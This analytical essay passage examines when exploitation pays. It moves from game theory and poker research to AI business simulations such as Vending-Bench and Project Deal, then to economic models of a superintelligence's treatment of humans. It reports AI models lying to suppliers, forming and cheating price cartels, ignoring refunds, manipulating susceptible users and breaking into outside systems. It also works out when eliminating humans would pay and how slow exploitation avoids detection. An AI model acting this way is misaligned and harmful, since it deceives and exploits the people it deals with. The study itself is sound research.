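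Riedel later developed the case with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that an institution run by AI systems could store a detailed record of its founders' values in many places and correct any copying errors. The systems could check one another against the record, and the institution could replace any that had drifted from it. A human dynasty has no equivalent, because a king can write down his wishes but his grandson may ignore them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years or more.

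The claim is about what would be possible under demanding conditions. The AI systems would have to follow the founders' values reliably in circumstances the founders never imagined. The institution would have to dominate its rivals or reach a lasting agreement with them, so that no outside power could destroy it. The founders would also have to get the instructions right at the start, because a system designed to resist every later change would preserve mistakes too.

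## Exploiting a pattern that others can change

A single victim can sometimes stop exploitation by changing a habit, whereas a coalition forms only if weak parties are willing to take risks together. If burglars rob a house on Thursdays because the family is always out, the robberies give the family a reason to go out on other evenings instead. The family can do this without catching, punishing or even resenting the burglars.

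Burglars who come every Thursday have a habit of their own, which the police can learn. An agent that exploits someone else's weakness therefore risks losses as well as an end to its gains.

### Always playing paper

Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the winner of each round gains 1 point from the loser. If you always choose paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors, you win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. But if your opponent notices and switches to always choosing scissors, you lose 1 point a round.

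The balanced strategy, which chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability, breaks even on average against any opponent. Always playing paper does better only if the opponent has switched in fewer than 20 per cent of the rounds. At exactly 20 per cent, the two strategies do equally well, because a player who always plays paper gains 0.25 in each of four rounds and loses 1 in the fifth.

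A player who watches the results can do better. If the opponent switches to scissors after 60 rounds, the player has already won 15. Playing paper for another 40 rounds would lose 40, but a player who returns to the balanced strategy after five losses keeps 10. If the opponent switches to the balanced strategy instead, the player stops gaining but keeps the earlier winnings.

Mixing in some rock makes paper much safer, because rock beats scissors.

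| Player's strategy | Average gain before the opponent adapts | Largest average loss afterwards | Share of adapted rounds at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 | 20% |
| Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | Always |

The mixture keeps two-thirds of the gain with a third of the risk.

Real players have habits like these and respond to each other's. About 35 per cent of people open with rock, according to the essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*. *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, a study of a million games on Facebook, found that most people played in a way consistent with the balanced strategy at least some of the time, but also used information about their opponents' past moves.

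### Exploiting weak poker players safely

The largest average loss in the table above is what game theorists call a strategy's exploitability. Poker researchers have worked hard to keep it low. A program that plays an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker will not lose in the long run, but it wins less from weak opponents than a program designed to beat them.

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built an approximate best response to each of seven poker programs. They then played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table gives results for four of the seven targets, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

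| Target | Best response, against its target | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, against its target | Restricted response, average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

A60 played so badly that the best response to A60 won nearly three times as much from it as it would have won from a player who folded every hand. Yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. The near-equilibrium program beat A60 by only 93, but it averaged 56 overall and didn't lose to any opponent.

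The restricted responses in the last two columns are a compromise. To calculate one, the player assumes that the opponent will follow the predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise do whatever hurts the player most. This gives an equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response when p = 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the mixture of paper and rock is the restricted response for any p between two-thirds and eight-ninths. Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response could lose only about 100 in the worst case. All seven came out ahead on average.

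The experiment used fixed programs as opponents, so it measured the harm from wrong predictions but not from opponents who adapt. Adaptation does the same kind of harm, though, by making a correct prediction wrong.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents a newer method, which calculates the worst average loss a strategy could suffer and rejects the strategy if that loss exceeds a set limit. In a poker game with a six-card deck, a restricted response to one flawed opponent achieved 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. The limit holds even if the opponent knows the strategy and adapts to it, although bad luck can still cause larger losses. However, the method works only in games small enough to calculate the worst case exactly, which nobody can do for a labour market.

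Some methods risk only what the opponent has already given away. Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that exploiting an opponent always puts the player's guaranteed result at risk, then disproved this in 2015. Their solution depends on "gifts", which are mistakes that lose even against an equilibrium strategy. Suppose players of rock-paper-scissors could also forfeit a round. If the opponent forfeited once, the player would be one point ahead and could then play paper for one round without risk of ending up behind.

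In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move breaks even on average against the balanced strategy, so a player who uses that strategy gains nothing from an opponent's habits. Exploiting a habit means departing from the strategy, which always risks a loss.

### Risking what cooperation has earned

Cooperation also exposes an agent to exploitation. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) applied the idea of risking only past gains to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*. With the standard payoffs, an agent can guarantee itself 1 a round by defecting, and it loses that 1 if it cooperates with a defector. An agent that is 0.3 ahead of its guarantee can therefore cooperate with a probability of 0.3 without expecting to fall below the guarantee. If the partner responds by cooperating, the agent gets further ahead and can risk more.

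The amount at risk can start very small. If each round's cooperation earns back as much in the next round as it risked, Roman and colleagues' formula implies that a 1 per cent chance of cooperating can grow to certainty in about ten rounds.

Agents trained on this principle played a game in which 100 rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 75 and 100 rounds of mutual defection earn 25. Two of these agents earned 34.1 each when they started with nothing to risk, and 45.4 each when both started with some risk capital. Starting with risk capital lowered an agent's score against a constant defector only from 24.8 to 24.6. An agent trained to cooperate without the protection of this principle earned only 9.9 against the defector.

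Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect an agent from getting less than its fair share. An agent using it could keep accepting an extortioner's terms, because they still leave it with more than the guaranteed 1 a round.

### When gains in training become losses in use

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers make the same mistake as the player who always chooses paper. They train and test systems in a world that doesn't respond to the systems' behavior, then release them among people, institutions and other programs that do. In one imagined scenario, AI booking systems make fake restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants still end up with empty tables.

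Their position paper defines a self-undermining property. Take the small change to a system's policy that most improves its performance on past data. The policy is self-undermining if the same change makes the system perform worse once others have responded to it. In symbols, this happens when

∇J(train) · ∇J(deploy) < 0

where J(train) is performance on past data, J(deploy) is performance after release, and ∇ marks the direction in which each improves fastest.

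In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a player deliberately chooses paper in a share x of rounds and plays the balanced strategy in the rest. The opponent, who used to favour rock, responds by playing scissors in the same share x of rounds. This lowers the player's average gain from 0.25x to 0.25x − 1.25x².

| Share of rounds in which the player deliberately chooses paper | Gain per 1,000 rounds on past data | Gain per 1,000 rounds after the opponent responds |
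|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 0 |
| 50% | 125 | −188 |
| 100% | 250 | −1,000 |

Above 10 per cent, the policy undermines itself, because playing paper more often looks better on past data but earns less. The best share is still 10 per cent, not zero. This is therefore a reason to exploit less, and a reason to stop entirely only if others respond to even the slightest exploitation.

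Trivedi and colleagues give four conditions that produce the property when the responses are strong enough:

- Other parties choose their best responses to the system.
- Those responses change smoothly as the system's policy changes.
- The pattern would remain profitable if everyone else stood still.
- The responses harm the system's performance.

The proof adds the direct gain from exploiting the pattern more to the indirect loss from others' responses, and the total is negative if the loss is larger. The proof is correct, but the fourth condition and the requirement that others respond strongly assume much of the conclusion. The proposition describes when exploitation undermines itself but doesn't establish how often that happens.

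Trivedi and colleagues describe three channels of adaptation. In the behavioural channel, people change their habits and skills. In the institutional channel, organisations rewrite their rules, as universities did when students began using AI writing tools. In the algorithmic channel, programs respond to other programs. Search engines, for example, change their ranking rules to defeat spam, and spammers then work out the new rules. Pricing algorithms also adjust to each other.

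These examples show that adaptation is common, but it doesn't always hurt the exploiter. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation became worse at finding their own way. That would help a company that wanted to overcharge them, because they would find it harder to manage without its product. The partners who learn to cooperate with an extortioner also adapt in its favour. Here the fourth condition fails, and exploitation becomes more profitable as its victims adjust.

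### Exploiters that expect a response

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why even a more capable system might not be able to predict others' responses and plan for them. Past data cannot show how people would react to a system unlike any before it. People who know that a system is predicting them may act differently. And the possible combinations of responses from many people, institutions and programs quickly become too numerous to model. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that traders in financial markets tend to eliminate a profitable pattern once it becomes predictable.

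These are good reasons to doubt that any system could predict everyone's responses in detail, but an exploiter may not need to. The player who stops playing paper after five losses hasn't predicted anything, and a restricted response limits losses without a forecast of how the opponent will change. The learning-aware agents described earlier anticipated how their partners would learn and used this to extort them. A trader who finds a pattern first can also profit before others eliminate it. Trivedi and colleagues themselves cite a study of cryptocurrency exchanges which found that profitable price differences often lasted for days.

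They also argue that important decisions in an open society must be open to challenge, so an AI system could not legitimately impose its plans even if its predictions were perfect. This requirement restrains a system only if people can enforce it or the system cares about legitimacy.

How quickly each side adapts matters as much as foresight. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while institutions may take months or years to respond. Suppose legislators need 300 days to close a loophole, and a system needs 10 days to find another. The system can then exploit a loophole for 300 of every 310 days, even though legislators eventually close every one. If legislators needed only 10 days and the system needed 300, exploiting loopholes would hardly be worth the effort.

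An exploiter with foresight may also take less at a time, because small losses are harder to notice. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors judges only by its results, and becomes suspicious when they are two standard deviations worse than expected by chance. If the player always chooses paper, the opponent becomes suspicious after about 44 rounds, when the player is about 11 wins ahead. If the player deliberately chooses paper in only a tenth of the rounds and plays randomly in the rest, suspicion takes about 4,300 rounds, and the player is then about 108 wins ahead. The more restrained player gains a tenth as much per round, but the opponent loses nearly ten times as much in total before noticing.

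Even victims who notice may not be able to protect themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone can choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, and not even a superintelligence could beat that strategy on average. Few real situations offer such a safe option. Sick people still need medicine and the hiker in the desert still needs water, even if they know that these needs make them predictable.

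So an exploiter that ignores how others respond is likely to take too much wherever its victims can change their behaviour in time. An exploiter that anticipates their response can take less, stop sooner or choose victims who cannot change. The argument does not show that it would earn more by treating its victims fairly.

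## What exploitation has earned AI systems so far

Researchers and AI companies have let AI systems run shops, haggle, write advertisements and set prices, mostly in simulations. In many of these trials, exploitation benefited the AI system by the measure the researchers used. But few of those who lost out could see what was happening, and most trials ended before those who noticed could do much about it.

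### Lies to suppliers

The most detailed evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well AI models run a business. In its first simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model researched products, emailed suppliers and told a second program how to stock a vending machine and price the goods. The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for one simulated year and scores the model only on its final bank balance.

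The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each model started with $500, and the balances below are averages over six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined price cartels when it had competitors |
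| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competing supplier matched the invented price, about a quarter less than Opus 5.5 had been paying.

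An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, gained even more by falsely claiming to be loyal to a supplier. According to the unofficial site Claude World, it told the supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had been buying from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent and received one more order.

In both cases the supplier lost money and had no way to check the claim. The lies clearly paid off in those dealings, but how much they added over the year is much harder to tell. The model that never lied earned the most, so lying was not necessary for a high score. That doesn't show that the others would have earned more by being honest, because the models also differ in skill.

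Claude Opus 4.8 shows why it is difficult to attribute a model's earnings to its honesty. Andon Labs found no deception in its runs, and it earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that it also sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine mostly empty. Honesty may explain part of its weaker bargaining, since it accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 negotiated, but it doesn't explain the failure to keep the machine stocked.

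Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 could mislead in a similar way. Opus 5.5 refused to collude and earned about $1,950 less, but these were solo runs, with no competitors to collude with.

Customers were easier to exploit than suppliers. Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six runs against competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It deliberately ignored requests from people it owed money, though it never lied to customers directly. Opus 4.6 had done much the same, and its end-of-year review listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Unlike the suppliers, these customers knew they had lost money, but they could complain only to the business that was ignoring them.

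### Cartels that their own members cheated

In another version of the simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the results of a July 2026 round were about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The models knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms for them.

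According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the first cartel in that round began when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The wholesale price was $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

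Some invented sales figures show why cheating was tempting. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns $19.50 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it earns $57.60 a day until the others match it, and $19.20 a day after that. If they match it after one day, the cheat has gained $38.10 and then loses 30 cents a day, so the losses take 127 days to cancel the gain. Matching the cheat's price was therefore a very weak punishment. If the others had cut their prices to $1.50 instead, the gain would have disappeared in two days.

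Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later made similar proposals. It offered rivals cheap wholesale goods if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. The management accepted complaints throughout but never acted on them.

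Other Claude models behaved similarly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of water to $3. Opus 4.6 also directed rivals to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they were desperate for stock. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

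A cartel's members exploit their customers together and may also exploit each other, but models don't seem to have needed collusion to earn a lot. The three models in the September Arena games did not collude and averaged about $8,850 each, compared with about $5,870 for the three in July. Because different models played in the two rounds, this shows that models could do well without a cartel, but not that the July models would have done better without one.

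The instructions may have encouraged ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. Such a threat gives a model a reason to out-earn the others as well as to increase its own total. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, a bonus for beating one's partner was enough to make some people play like extortioners.

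### High prices without an agreement

Pricing programs can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Trivedi and colleagues cite the best-known demonstration, a 2020 paper in which Emilio Calvano and three other economists simulated markets where simple learning programs repeatedly set prices and learned only from their own profits. Nobody instructed the programs to collude, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other responded with a price war that lasted a few rounds, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

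Here the threat of retaliation protected exploitation. Each seller avoided undercutting the other because it expected to suffer for it, as the retaliation argument predicts. But the customers paying the high prices couldn't retaliate. They were also unlikely to notice they were being overcharged, because there was no secret agreement to discover and no competitive price for comparison. They might have switched to an outside seller with lower prices, but the basic model had only two firms.

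The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was doubtful that the result would apply to real markets. Language models don't have this limitation. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pairs of agents using GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, again without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, and the agents charged less when reminded that undercutting a competitor usually brings in more sales. Their written plans often mentioned wanting to avoid price wars.

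The models in the vending-machine cartels put their proposals in emails, which a regulator could have read. If competing sellers simply learn to match each other's high prices, investigators have much less evidence to find.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

An AI system can also take a larger share by negotiating better, without lying or colluding. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend. AI agents then negotiated for them over one week, and nobody could intervene.

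Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The only real market was one of the all-Opus ones, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned which market was real and how the four differed only after completing a survey about all of them.

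Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. If the two effects add up, the same item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. Half of the items sold for $12 or less, so that is a large difference. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

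People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. If the model made no difference to their preferences, a split at least that favourable to Opus would still occur about one time in six.

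These employees also knew more than an ordinary customer would, because they saw results from four versions of the same market. Someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't normally find out that a better agent would have got $65. The threat of switching agents therefore didn't restrain anyone, even though switching would have been easy.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. The model mattered far more than the instructions, so a user could gain at someone else's expense without intending to.

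Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what a fair price would have been. Deals between two Opus agents, which averaged $18.63, offer a rough standard. When Opus sold to Haiku, the average was $24.18. The items were not identical, so only part of this gap is likely to reflect bargaining skill. No one lost real money, because the mixed markets were not the real one, and the participants were volunteers and colleagues. In a real market, the gains would go to the stronger agent's user rather than the agent.

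People have also exploited an AI negotiator. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* describes a month in 2025 when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees talked it into discounts, sometimes after they had already bought something. It sold items below cost and gave away a tungsten cube. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said dealing with human customers was the main reason the model did worse there than in simulations, where other programs played the customers.

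### Telling people what they want to hear

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences and measured how the training affected the models' honesty. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and learned from the audiences' reactions.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
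| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest even when their instructions told them to stay truthful. Gains and deception rose together, but the figures don't measure how much of each gain came from deception. Training could also have made the pitches more persuasive in honest ways. The audiences judged only what they read. Simulated shoppers never received the products, so they couldn't be disappointed and avoid the seller next time.

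A model can also learn to exploit only the people who are easiest to exploit. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave higher ratings when the model manipulated them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. In one case, a model playing a therapist encouraged a recovering drug user to take the drug again.

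The susceptible users were the least likely to object, since the manipulation pleased them. Other people would rarely have seen it. If one user in fifty is susceptible, someone who reads 20 random conversations has only about a one in three chance of seeing any with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues also tried filtering out harmful answers during training, which helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others. The adaptation argument would predict this shift to subtler manipulation from an exploiter with a choice of victims, but here training produced it without any planning by the model.

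Exploiting everyone at once is much more visible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. After the release, users mocked and complained about the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The small trial measured whether people liked the answers but not how they would feel about a system that praised nearly everything.

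OpenAI could reverse the change because the flattery was obvious and the company cared what its users thought. A model that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in service much longer.

### After AI agents broke into outside systems

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training, and a US senator opened an inquiry into the company. Federal regulators were already examining several AI developers. OpenAI later dropped the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

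Most simulations leave out consequences like these. The organisations that suffered the break-ins had to investigate and repair the damage, and OpenAI lost training time and the income from a release. It isn't clear that the agents lost anything they cared about, because their tests were over and the model that OpenAI decided not to release was a later one.

Like damage to a company's reputation, such consequences deter an agent only if it expects them and wants to avoid them. The pauses and the inquiry don't show that the agents had weighed either possibility. They might have behaved the same way even if they had expected to shut down every AI company, or they might never have considered what would happen after the test.

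Developers could still make exploitation less common by retraining or withholding models that exploit others. This would work more like natural selection than deterrence, because it would change which models remain in use whether or not any model fears a penalty. How well it works depends on what developers select for. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, it is very good at doing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what its user wants.

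### Gains measured before the bill arrives

In these trials, exploitation worked most reliably when its victims did not notice it or could not respond. The supplier could not check an invented quote, and the employees rated Haiku's deals as fair as Opus's even though they saw the results of all four markets. Customers owed refunds knew it but had no power over the seller. By contrast, a rival seller saw a price cut and matched it by the next day, and ChatGPT's users got an update withdrawn within a week.

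The tests may also make exploitation look more profitable than it would be in longer dealings, because a test that ends before anyone can discover the exploitation records the gain but none of the later losses. Suppose a seller with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 increases its sales by 6.3 per cent by deceiving customers. This is the gain in El and Zou's sales experiment, assuming all of it came from deception. If exposure would end the seller's business, deception loses money overall once the chance of exposure exceeds 0.7 per cent in each period. If exposure would permanently reduce its sales by only 10 per cent, deception remains profitable until that chance reaches 7 per cent.

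A known end date also distorts behaviour, even in a test that runs for a simulated year. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that countries earn points for territory they hold without an army. Agents using the best language models of the time earned high scores by disarming together, but programs designed to exploit these agents could easily succeed.

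Mukobi and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version with at least six players, that disarmament can be stable because the others would seize a cheat's territory. The exception is when everyone disarms two years before the end, such as in the eighth year of a ten-year game. A country that then cheats can take its neighbours' undefended territory before they have time to retaliate. Similarly, a vending machine operator who refuses refunds in the last month of the year leaves customers little time to retaliate.

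But a longer test would not necessarily favour restraint. Customers would have time to leave, but an exploiter would also have time to make them dependent on it, as Fable 5 planned to do with its competitor. With more time, a model might also learn which lies its suppliers never check.

The models in the July Arena round also knew they were in a simulation. They may have treated lying and price-fixing as moves in a game, and might behave better when real people could lose money. Petersson doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that AI models reliably do.

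## Whether a superintelligence would gain by sparing humans

The AI systems in those trials depended on people, who supplied the electricity, wrote the rules and could end the test at any time. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, might not depend on anyone. Nobody can test by experiment how it would treat people, so the debate relies on economic models and comparisons with rulers, horses and ants.

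The economist Henry Thompson argues that self-interest would probably stop a superintelligence from taking everything people have. He accepts much of what pessimists assume, imagining an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them, it needs zinc that people own.

### Buying, skimming, taxing and paying in advance

Thompson begins with the model described earlier, in which people can still punish the AI, perhaps by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI buys the zinc if that threat is credible and otherwise steals it.

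In the second model the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI then gets S in the first period and only s in each later one. Or it can skim a smaller amount, T, every period and leave people enough that they stay. With a discount factor of δ, stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ) in total and skimming is worth T/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

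δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The third model has no rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. But they produce much less after losing everything, so the AI's later income again falls to s and the same condition applies. This is Olson's stationary bandit model, with an AI as the ruler and T now a tax.

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. The AI then prefers taxing to stealing if its δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 in total and stealing 145. At 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105.

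Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough not to plunder humans, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more. He also warns against a proposal from some safety researchers to build AI systems that care only about the near future. Such systems might have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown, but a very powerful one would have more reason to plunder.

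In the last model the AI has only one chance to take anything. If people produce a lot of zinc, it will steal the lot, so they produce only what they need for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made. It can either ignore people or pay them in advance to make more. If trade is worth E to the AI and ignoring people is worth I, it pays in advance when

β ≥ I/E

where β is the weight it gives to goods that arrive later. If trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 40, for example, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapted this model from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

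The model behind the argument about credit leaves out threats. An AI that can't steal unmade zinc could still threaten to hurt people who refuse to make it. The model also ends once the zinc arrives, so the AI can never take its payment back. People could avoid losing the payment by asking for something they can use up at once, such as food or medical treatment, but that wouldn't stop the AI from forcing them to work.

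Thompson treats slavery as a form of the taxation model. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output enough, and would avoid torture that lowered it. The Caribbean planters who worked captives to death show how much this depends on whether the owner can replace the people.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, occurs only if people cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. People can avoid this outcome and still be treated very unfairly. In the second and third models, the AI never trades because skimming or taxing always earns it more. Exploitation therefore succeeds in these models, and only its most extreme form is self-defeating.

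Marginal Revolution's blog post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) publicised the paper's first version as a welcome step towards building a literature, not as the final word. A fuller model would need to include the option of eliminating humans.

### When patience counts against humans

None of Thompson's models includes the option of removing people and using their land and energy directly. A hypothetical example, not taken from Thompson, shows why this matters. Suppose the AI would lose 100 at the start by removing people, but could then get 40 a period by using those resources itself, instead of the 30 it collects in tax.

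| Discount factor (δ) | Total from stealing | Total from taxing | Total from elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 145 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 195 | 600 | 700 |
| 0.99 | 595 | 3,000 | 3,900 |

An impatient AI plunders, a moderately patient one taxes, and one with δ above 0.9 gains the most by eliminating humans, because it cares enough about the distant future for an extra 10 a period to make up for the initial loss. Clark's whale owner killed the last whale out of impatience, whereas here patience leads to elimination. Thompson's third condition therefore fails as a safeguard, since the long lifespan that he expects to protect people could make eliminating them worthwhile.

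The example may also be too favourable to taxation, because it assumes that an AI that eliminates people gets nothing from their existing stocks. If the AI seized the 100 that a thief would take in the first period, and then earned 40 in each later period, elimination would beat taxation at any δ above 0.75. Taxation would be the best policy only for δ between about 0.74 and 0.75.

But if using the resources directly yielded less than 30 a period, the AI would never gain more by eliminating people than by taxing them, however patient it was. So the AI's choice depends on whether people produce more for it than it could produce with the resources they use.

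Thompson comes closest to this problem when he considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He says it would have little reason to steal but might do enormous damage as a side effect of pursuing its goals. He suggests that people could bribe it to do less damage, provided both sides could define and enforce the deal cheaply enough. People would be willing to pay more to avoid greater harm.

People may be willing to give anything to be spared and still have nothing a superintelligence wants, just as a dying patient may have nothing to offer the seller of a drug. An AI that needed nothing from people would have no use for their bribe. If it did want something they owned, it might take it instead of bargaining for it.

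### Hamburgers and cat videos

Thompson's taxation model works only if people are worth taxing even though the AI can do everything better. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle, associated with the economist David Ricardo, that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. A superintelligence might make zinc more efficiently than people but prefer to spend its processing power on interstellar engineering.

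*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short essay, illustrates both the principle and its weakness. Suppose you need 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you make a video and trade it to the AI for two hamburgers, you both gain. You use 10,000 joules to get the hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get the video instead of 20.

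But the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that you used to make one. Trading with you saves it 10 joules, while taking your energy would gain it 10,000. The AI would rather trade with you than leave you alone, but it would much rather take your energy.

The essay adds that if you could make a hundred videos a day and the universe were going to last only one day, the AI would try to seize your energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. This leaves out most of what the AI might lose. At those odds the attempt gains it one video on average, so trying is worthwhile only if it would lose less than that by failing. If failure only ended the trade, the AI would lose the 1,000 joules it saves each day and would need at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If it had 100 times as much energy as you and would lose all of that too, it would need about a 99 per cent chance.

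So comparative advantage can make trade better than isolation, but the risk of a failed attack is what makes trade better than theft. The essay makes a similar point when it compares the AI with a country. Few countries are better than their neighbours at everything, and most of the value to an invader is in the other country's people and infrastructure, which war damages. Governments also have to persuade their own citizens to fight.

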